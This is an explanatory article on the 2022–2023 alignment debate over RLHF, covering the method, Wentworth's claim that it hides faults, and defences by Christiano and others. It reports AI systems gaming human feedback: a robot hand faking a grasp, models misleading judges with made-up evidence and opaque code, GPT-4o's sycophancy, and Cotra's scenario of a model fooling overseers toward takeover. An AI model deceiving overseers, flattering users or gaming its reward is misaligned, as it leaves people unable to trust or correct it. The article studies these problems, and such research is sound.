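# The 2022 to 2023 debate over whether RLHF research helps or harms alignment

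## What RLHF is and what the dispute was about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the method into deep learning in 2017, and OpenAI made it famous in November 2022 with ChatGPT.

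Many of the people who developed RLHF were worried about AI risk. Their field, AI alignment, studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than humans. In 2022 and 2023, researchers in the field disagreed about whether developing RLHF had been a good idea. Critics held that RLHF hid the faults of AI models, or that it made the models so much more useful that it brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders held that nobody could work on the harder alignment problems without first getting RLHF to work. Some of the disagreement was real, but some arose because people were answering different questions as if they were the same one.

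### The procedure

RLHF for chatbots starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it continues documents instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, trained with RLHF and related methods, gives Bush's name and dates of office and stops.

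The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The resulting model would at least attempt the task it was given. The three steps of RLHF proper came next.

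The first is to collect comparisons. Suppose, to use Lambert's example, a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model, sampled twice, might produce a brisk answer (you'll be fine, practise, get some sleep) and a gentler one that calls the worry normal and suggests a single run-through before resting. A contractor reads both and marks the gentler one as better. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They asked for rankings rather than scores because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. Rankings are still noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

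The next step is to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Each pair that a contractor has judged gives a loss $\ell$, which depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between the two scores:

$$\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they did not choose. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training averages $\ell$ over all the pairs from each prompt, then over the prompts, and adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the result.

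Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared the idea to Elo ratings in chess in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the reward model scores the gentle answer 1.2 and the brisk one 0.2 (invented numbers), it predicts that a contractor will prefer the gentle one with probability $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%. The contractor did prefer it, so the loss on that pair is only about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the gentle answer's score relative to the brisk one's. Adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions or the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

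Last comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one by the name of proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human reads these answers. The quantity to maximise is

$$E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

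where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model would have given it. $E$ means an average, here over prompts and over the answers the model itself writes. The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets its price. Ziegler and colleagues measured the movement from the pretrained model instead, but the idea is the same. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

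A perfect optimiser would produce a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the supervised model's probability reweighted by reward. For the panicking user, the gentle answer scores 1.2 and the brisk one 0.2, so training multiplies the odds of the gentle answer over the brisk one by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

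Making $\beta$ tiny to maximize reward is risky because the reward model only estimates what people like, based on the kinds of answers it has seen. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for the penalty, which keeps the language model in the region where the scores are still meaningful. The estimates are not especially accurate either. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

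Neither formula measures truth or usefulness, except as far as contractors notice them. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this early, when they used 60,000 human judgements to train a model to summarise articles and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The contractors preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and suspected that some contractors were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

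### How safety researchers came to build it

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from human choices to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they do. The version used in chatbots owes most to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has given his own account of its development.

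Christiano first wrote on the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it on those judgements. He expected this simple version to fail, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could overpower its overseers (a treacherous turn), when it would be too late to correct it. The fixes that interested him, such as having AI assistants help people judge harder work, all needed a system that could learn from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because of the cost.

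Paul Christiano's early essay *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, is about the cost of human feedback. It describes most of the later RLHF method: train an evaluator to predict human ratings, use the evaluator to train the system, and consider using comparisons instead of scores, because a scoring scale would need constant adjustment as the system improved.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered testing the idea with simulated feedback. His manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. Christiano and colleagues then trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took a few seconds to pick the better one. Between half an hour and five hours of this was enough for most of the tasks, with people judging under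 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for. The paper gave safety as a motive, citing worries about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

Christiano wanted to move to language models at once and hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, but by his own estimate he was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. An early prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and wanted to go beyond RLHF to debates between AI systems, started a larger team in 2018, and its work became the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The method did well on style in that paper. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which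 returned to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and improved the method until it looked ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to go back to theory.

InstructGPT followed in March 2022, trained by OpenAI's alignment team largely on prompts from OpenAI's own customers. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it still made simple mistakes. The dispute was largely over whether to read this as a safety result or a product result,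 because the same training had made the model more truthful and had made a small model more attractive than one over a hundred times its size.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and credited RLHF as crucial to the chatbot's success. RLHF has since become one of several training methods used together. Lambert describes it as the stage that shapes style and subtler human preferences, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

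### The argument and its dates

Alignment researchers were arguing about RLHF before ChatGPT existed. On 30 August 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, posted *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, which argued that RLHF makes problems harder to see and so harder to fix. Much of the debate that followed appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the forum's *RLHF* index page gives a fair picture of how unsettled people were. On 4 November 2022 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked there whether RLHF might solve outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective. Four days later another author posted an essay on strange behaviour in an OpenAI model, and on 19 November had to add that the model had not been trained with RLHF. On 29 January 2023 Segerie published a compendium of problems with RLHF.

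Buck Shlegeris, of the safety research group Redwood Research, tried to clear up the confusion on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Christiano published his defence of the early work on 25 January 2023, four days before Segerie's compendium. In July 2023 Casper and colleagues, including Segerie, published a long survey of the method's flaws, separating those that better practice could fix from those it could not.

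### The questions people were confusing

People kept asking whether RLHF was a promising alignment strategy or "just capabilities research", meaning work that only makes AI more powerful. In his post "Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is 'good'", Shlegeris said he thought this combined several questions with quite different answers. He wrote the post quickly and said that he had not justified everything in it.

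He thought RLHF with unaided humans was probably not enough to align a powerful AI. He called it the plan of people who "didn't really try much at all", though he didn't think it was certain to fail. When human judges can't tell whether an action is good, their feedback can't select for good actions, and when they are wrong, it selects for deceiving them. Even perfect feedback would not catch a model that behaved well only until it had a chance to seize power. He said that few alignment researchers were seriously proposing this plan, and that many of those working on RLHF shared his worries about it.

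Shlegeris thought RLHF could very likely be part of a plan that does work. In the best plan he knew of, human judges have AI and software to help them, and a separate team looks for inputs that make the model behave badly. He acknowledged that he was using "RLHF" more broadly here, to mean training on any overseer's evaluations, whether or not the overseer has help. He thought RLHF in this sense was too general to be called an alignment plan, much like backpropagation, the algorithm used to adjust the parameters of nearly every neural network. He granted that any such training favours models that merely look aligned, but he knew of no competitive alternative.

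Early RLHF research did some good, because people were going to need these techniques eventually and starting early would make them more mature by the time they mattered.

He thought RLHF research had quite plausibly sped up AI by a noticeable amount, and that this was probably bad. He would not say whether the harm outweighed the good, and he was less sure than most LessWrong commenters that faster progress was bad at that point.

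On whether people should do more of this research, he distinguished between building on RLHF and merely improving it. He thought building on it, for instance with AI-assisted oversight, was promising, and he expected much of the best alignment research to look like that. Merely improving it, say by getting the same result from fewer human judgements, probably helped alignment a little but might also make AI more powerful, so he thought it better done in private. He normally advised people not to work on this second kind of research and funders not to pay for it.

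He also addressed two smaller worries. He did not think RLHF was more dangerous than other ways of getting useful work out of a language model, such as careful prompting or filtering (generating many outputs and keeping the best). He agreed that models that look aligned on the surface would fool some researchers and policymakers. But he argued that a little RLHF is enough to produce such models, so a boycott by safety researchers would have changed little.

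The advice on funding is the weakest part. One commenter pointed out that if RLHF needed far fewer judgements, developers could have experts make them with plenty of time to think, which might improve safety as much as the elaborate schemes Shlegeris preferred. Those schemes also make AI more capable. Shlegeris had partly conceded this in the post, writing that everyone would be much better off if RLHF needed thousands of labels from a highly skilled team instead of millions. Another commenter complained that Shlegeris argued carefully for answers hardly anyone disputed, but gave almost no direct argument that building on RLHF is promising, the answer that mattered most to people choosing what to work on. Shlegeris replied that some of the other answers were more controversial than that.

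## The argument that RLHF research hides problems

Wentworth's case against RLHF begins with how engineers usually get things right. They try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* he calls this the iterative design loop, and he argues that RLHF breaks it:

1. If the loop can align powerful AI, people will probably see the problems, fix them and survive.
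2. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds in which the loop fails, and research meant to prevent that should aim at those worlds.
3. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to a human judge, so it removes the faults that judges notice and leaves the ones they overlook.
4. Nobody can fix a fault that nobody sees, so a catastrophic error may arrive without any warning.

He concluded that RLHF was "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes, because it was the only one he knew of that made problems less visible.

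Alignment researchers already had two standard explanations of how the loop might fail. AI might become more capable so suddenly that nobody gets a second try, or it might behave well in order to deceive its testers. (A commenter suggested that the real problem is any irreversible catastrophe, fast or slow, because it limits the number of tries, and Wentworth agreed.) Wentworth focused on more ordinary failures that require neither a sudden jump in capability nor deception by the AI.

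Another commenter pointed out that worlds where the loop fails are worth working on only if people can make progress there, and most technical progress comes from iteration. Wentworth's premises cover where the danger is but not how tractable it is. He could partly answer that people can try to repair the loop by making hidden problems visible. That would also explain why he objected so strongly to a method that he thought hid them.

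### The executive and the robot hand

In Wentworth's main analogy, a software executive worried about errors in the company's product pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time because nobody is finding the new faults.

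Wentworth's example from machine learning is a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. They gave feedback based on what they could see, and the neural network learned to hold the hand in front of the ball, which looked to them like a grasp. People make some mistakes systematically, and training on their judgements favours whatever behaviour benefits from those mistakes. The network did not need to be clever or have any notion of deceiving anyone, and Wentworth stressed that this happens even with weak systems.

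The two examples support Wentworth's argument better than the bare claim that RLHF leaves invisible faults behind. If training fixes nine visible faults and leaves a tenth that nobody could have seen anyway, the tenth is no better hidden than before, and the product has nine fewer faults. The only loss is whatever the nine might have taught people about the tenth, which could be a lot if they had a common cause. In the robot hand example, training turned an obvious failure into one that looked like success, and Wentworth's argument depends on that happening often.

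He anticipated the objection that companies constantly reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He answered that large organisations do hide problems, that the public often learns of them only after a disaster, and that 20th-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone. One commenter thought this left out competition, because a company that hides too many problems usually goes bankrupt, and a government that does so loses an election, long before either threatens the world. Someone else replied that a single powerful AI might have no rivals to keep it in check.

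The rest of the post is about loops that fail for reasons other than RLHF. In one story, a future language model designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, but its user never thinks to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb, and testing the generator would not prompt the question. In another, which Wentworth took from Christiano's earlier writing, trial and error works well for finding out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but doesn't help Bob work out whether he should. Optimising for what people can measure may improve only the measurement. These stories support Wentworth's pessimism about iteration in general, but provide little evidence about whether RLHF makes matters worse.

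Others had warned about the method before him. In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described a company that trains one powerful model on many kinds of task using human feedback. In the post's *Appendices*, she expected this approach to end in an AI takeover even if developers tested for bad behaviour and trained it away. She considered several simple fixes and thought each would change the model's tactics but not its motive. One fix was to have better-informed people check how honestly the model treats less-informed ones. A capable model could work out who the company's best-informed judges were and always behave as if they were watching, but it would still gain by fooling them.

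Cotra warned against scaling up RLHF. She hoped people would become worried enough to switch to a strategy designed to prevent takeover. Wentworth also condemned research on RLHF. In the comments on his post, he said that alignment researchers who worked on it did nothing to improve humanity's chances, even in worlds where RLHF basically works.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Wentworth said this to Richard Ngo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, with whom he had been arguing since before he wrote the post. By Wentworth's account, Ngo had said that Wentworth would fail an "intellectual Turing test" on the value of small empirical steps, meaning that he could not describe the opposing view well enough to pass for someone who held it. Wentworth says that he then passed, that Ngo admitted it, and that the episode helped prompt the post.

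Ngo called the argument "structurally invalid" because Wentworth had divided the possibilities into worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails, as if nothing could move humanity from one group to the other. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If iteration can work more or less well, and people survive when it works well enough, then progress on RLHF might improve it enough for them to survive. Ngo thought RLHF probably would help, "if not overused". With that qualification, he conceded that RLHF does hide problems and that this could come to outweigh the good it does by fixing others. He also allowed that iteration might need to work too well for RLHF to make the difference.

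Wentworth replied that Ngo was asking whether RLHF could be part of a solution, when the question was what difference alignment researchers made by working on it. He argued that companies fix visible faults unprompted: customers complain, engineers file bug reports, testers look for trouble, and a machine learning company's obvious remedy is to collect the bad cases and train them away. The problems that RLHF can solve would therefore get solved without any alignment researcher thinking about them. On this view, RLHF may well be useful even if alignment researchers' work on it makes little difference.

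Ngo answered that Wentworth was still leaving out intermediate possibilities. RLHF might work only because people did a lot of research on it in advance. Or it might not work, but finding that out early would give people time to develop something better.

Wentworth then accepted that he was making a substantive claim about how likely those middle worlds are. He thought they were rare enough to neglect, and that it would take "a really weird accident" for ordinary commercial work to fall just short and for extra RLHF research to make up the gap. As an invented example, suppose commercial work will bring alignment to 500 on some scale, RLHF research adds 2, and the level needed for survival is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The research would then change the outcome in 2 cases out of 1,000.

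But any other research programme that adds 2 points has the same odds. Uncertainty about the threshold is a reason to look for work that adds more points, and it counts against RLHF only if RLHF adds few, as Wentworth thought it did. He was generally suspicious of plans to do slightly more of what everybody already does, and expected the usual methods to handle the remaining risks badly. Ngo thought that effort has the most effect in cases where people might miss the threshold by a little, so those cases could deserve priority even if they made up 5% of the possibilities rather than 50%.

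Ngo also noticed that Wentworth's stated position, which divided worlds into easy and hard ones, differed slightly from his actual one. Wentworth had said that relying on iteration would fail to align powerful AI "with probability close to 1", which implies that nearly all worlds are hard. Wentworth agreed, and explained that he had been giving the version with the fewest assumptions. By the end he was also willing to discuss how useful iteration is, as Ngo had wanted, instead of whether it works. They still disagreed mostly about Wentworth's near-certainty that iteration would fail, which he supported with the fusion generator example and the passage about Bob. Ngo found it odd to rest so much on a passage by Christiano, who thought the effect far less important than Wentworth did.

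Neither of them noted that Wentworth's point about companies weakens his own claim that the research does harm. If companies will train away visible faults whatever alignment researchers do, they will hide the other faults too. The research would then be redundant, which is a reason to do something else but hardly makes it "uniquely terrible". It did real damage only if safety researchers brought RLHF about sooner, or spread it further, than companies would have done alone.

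### Would leaving the faults visible have helped?

In his January 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano mostly discussed what the early work had made possible, but he also addressed the charge that RLHF hides problems. He granted that some bad outputs look fine. But researchers can and do still train models without RLHF, so they can still study the untreated faults. They can also deliberately use a weak overseer, someone who judges with less time or knowledge, and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made it much easier to produce realistic examples of what worried Wentworth, a model that misleads or overpowers its overseers, because a model has to be training on people's judgements before anybody can watch it learn to exploit them.

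A related argument was that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security and lets them put off more fundamental fixes. Christiano thought this assumed far too much about what developers would do without RLHF. He argued that most of the problems RLHF fixes also have cruder fixes, and that a company without RLHF would try many of those first. If they all failed, it would adopt RLHF, which was steadily getting easier. Shlegeris had earlier made a similar point about a boycott.

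This seems right about companies, but it is less reassuring about the faults. A model that hasn't been trained with RLHF is useful for studying the faults RLHF removes, but it doesn't have the faults RLHF creates. To find those, researchers need to compare the model before and after RLHF, and they need someone who knows the right answers.

### Later evidence

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgments of model outputs with the right answers, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem. The researchers got the right answers about the passages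 from several readers who had no time limit, and they checked each program with an average of 34 automated tests. People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

One reading model learned from people's evaluations of arguments, and another from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The programming model did not learn from human feedback, because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, it was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this stand-in after seeing that people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests.

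Correctness barely changed under any of the three rewards, but the judges approved more outputs and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
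| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the first of these rewards, people judging a choice between two answers did worse than chance. The last column matters most for Wentworth's argument because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how well the errors were hidden, not how many there were.

The trained reading models produced made-up evidence that people found more convincing, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced tangled code that was hard to check by reading. In one case, as with the robot hand, its program passed every test the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so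 less effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem was what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly caught a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

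The experiment strongly supports the claim that RLHF can make errors harder to see. It leaves unclear how much this happens in commercial products, because the models were small and the judges had little time. OpenAI's InstructGPT, by contrast, made things up less often than GPT-3. The study is also a fair example of the research Christiano had in mind, since the researchers kept the earlier model, deliberately used weak overseers and checked them against better ones. But they could only do this because the correct answers were already known, and Wentworth worries most about cases where nobody knows them.

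A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on human feedback from users rather than paid contractors, in the form of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer to be agreed with.

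The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. This is very close to Wentworth's example of the executive, with users' approval serving as both the bonus and the dashboard.

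The loop did work, and quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. But OpenAI discovered the problem by releasing the model to the public. That is a tolerable way to discover flattery, but Wentworth was writing about errors that people might not survive.

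Human feedback is not the only training signal that can hide faults. Wen and colleagues used automated tests to train a programming model, and people still became worse at catching its wrong programs. That counts against the word "uniquely", although the researchers had chosen those tests to imitate the way people check code. Wentworth made a broader version of the argument, in which a company sees a problem, tries to train it away, and ends up training the model not to show it. The GPT-4o update suggests a narrower remedy than giving up on human feedback, which is to keep some signs of trouble out of the training signal so that they stay informative.

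A defender of RLHF can reasonably point out that people found the problem both times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of examples can't include faults that nobody has found. How people found the problems is more informative. Wen and colleagues had the correct answers to check against, and OpenAI had a very large number of users.

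## The argument that RLHF research helps, and the dispute over how much it sped up AI

Christiano's January 2023 defence of RLHF research starts from the view that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. Before RLHF existed, a researcher who wanted to study a subtler danger, such as a model that deceives its overseers, had to argue that human feedback would not remove it, even though nobody had built such a system or seen one fail that way. Christiano thought most people would find this unconvincing, especially while ordinary models misbehaved in many mundane ways.

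He also thought that people learn more about a method's failures by building it than by arguing about it. There were reasonable arguments that RLHF would eventually go wrong, but he saw "real, huge uncertainties" and thought the safety community took weak arguments too seriously. Much of the earlier alignment research addressed problems that RLHF solves, so it mattered only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human judgement. Once researchers found out whether it did, they would know which problems were left.

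Two more ambitious proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling, also need the same parts and build directly on RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a new AI system with the help of assistants trained in earlier rounds. Christiano considered both plausible ways to align AI somewhat more capable than humans.

Christiano had sketched a design of this kind in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. A single model proposes plans and answers questions about them. People with AI help rate the consequences of the plans and the accuracy of the answers, and the model is rewarded according to those ratings. Because both jobs use the same data and the same internal workings, whatever the model learns as a planner should also be available to it as a supervisor. Christiano was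 working on the case where this fails, and the planner uses knowledge that never reaches the supervisor's answers. Without the AI help and the question-answering, the design is ordinary RLHF.

Christiano's last argument was that RLHF research builds practical skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and most prominent pessimists, often dismissed plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of them were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human judges, and that people build complicated things by taking small steps. He thought the implicit alternative was an alignment community that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI useful, and then had to carry out its own proposals with no engineering experience.

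He did not count all work on RLHF as alignment progress, and thought researchers should have to show that their work addressed an important failure. His examples of such work included getting correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge the results, and finding cases where a model has information it does not report. He also accepted that his case would mostly fail if the whole approach were impractical, because a first step towards it would then have little value. But he thought the existing arguments made it plausible that models would turn deceptive despite simple countermeasures, and did not justify being 90% rather than 50% confident that this would happen.

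### What came after the first step

Some of the next steps followed quickly. Ouyang and colleagues pointed to a 2021 project on summarising whole books that used RLHF as a central method. People can't easily judge a summary of a book they haven't read, so the task has some of the difficulty of overseeing an AI that knows more than the people judging it.

Christiano admitted in the comments on his post that he had expected debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. He called this the most compelling argument he knew against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on ideas that can be tested on small models.

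The admission weakens some parts of his case more than others. The engineering experience was useful regardless of what the models could do, and people could study how RLHF fails as soon as it existed. But starting early on RLHF did much less to advance work on debate if the models weren't ready for debate anyway.

Commercial training has since moved in a somewhat different direction. The newer reinforcement learning that Lambert describes reuses much of RLHF's machinery, but a computer checks the answers, so nobody has to do the hard part of judging them. Where human judgement was still necessary, it was not always assisted, as with the user ratings used in the GPT-4o update. Later methods clearly use parts of RLHF, but it is much less clear that those methods would work for overseeing an AI more capable than its judges, which Christiano's claim depends on.

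### The charge of acceleration

Critics also argued that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He said that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, but that by then other people would certainly have developed it. He expected safety research in general to cause only a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed it up.

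He also disliked the strategy of slowing AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in order to keep taxes painful, so that the public would oppose new ones.

Christiano also made the overhang argument, that much of any delay from avoiding RLHF would be lost later. People would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to invest when they realised their mistake. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when AI was close to being dangerous, and a late rush would shorten that period. One commenter asked whether it wouldn't be better for everyone to decide, at that point, not to rush.

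The overhang argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. If that claim is true, avoiding RLHF would have created very little overhang. The argument works better as a fallback for readers who think RLHF mattered a lot.

Another commenter thought Christiano's reasoning made his own work pointless, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his developing it did neither good nor harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a great deal, and that in most of science it is the main effect anything has. But if safety researchers brought the benefits forward, they may have brought the profits forward too. Christiano argued that OpenAI's team had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have had it ready by the time it did. If so, the early start gave researchers years of learning without bringing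 products forward. This argument depends on whether others would have been ready by November 2022.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought they would not. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercialisation, and that people defending the research had told him it wasn't. Now ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that it was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of its success. No other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF since GPT-3 came out, except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years, which gave rivals even longer to catch up.)

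Christiano also attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to ordinary users, making it easy to try, and releasing it to a public that hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought the team under John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka did not find this persuasive, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had made the case against it forcefully.

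Schulman's account in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel partly supports Christiano. Schulman had moved his team to language models after GPT-3, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, so a second shock was already coming. GPT-4's timing is a good reason to discount the effect of releasing ChatGPT. But it is a poor reason to discount the effect of RLHF, because the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used OpenAI's existing reinforcement learning methods for following instructions.

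Christiano and Habryka then tried to settle their dispute over the $10 billion estimate. Christiano first objected that if every important event were given an estimate this large, the estimates would add up to far more than what they were meant to explain. He said that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and other factors together had to account for 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%", and asked Habryka for a total.

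Habryka guessed a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including large companies' internal spending. He thought the total might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, came from how well products did. A $10 billion share would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

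Christiano had been imagining a much smaller total. Against $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is a rise of 2% to 5%, and he was happy to accept that. He also corrected his own objection, in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but their typical effects don't, because some push investment up while others push it down. Suppose 100 independent causes each move investment by $10 billion in one direction or the other. The typical movement of the total, its standard deviation, is

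$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

billion dollars, and not the $1,000 billion that comes from adding the effects together. A hundred different events could therefore each have a $10 billion effect without contradiction. If Habryka's $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, which is a more modest claim than 8% to 20%. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly.

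Another commenter thought the total was far too high. A company that spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with two dollars going to equipment for each dollar of salary, would be paying about 55,000 people $300,000 each. The companies in question had 100,000 to 200,000 staff at the time. The commenter guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion. A lower total would help Habryka's argument, because $10 billion would be a larger share of it, unless ChatGPT's effect were also smaller.

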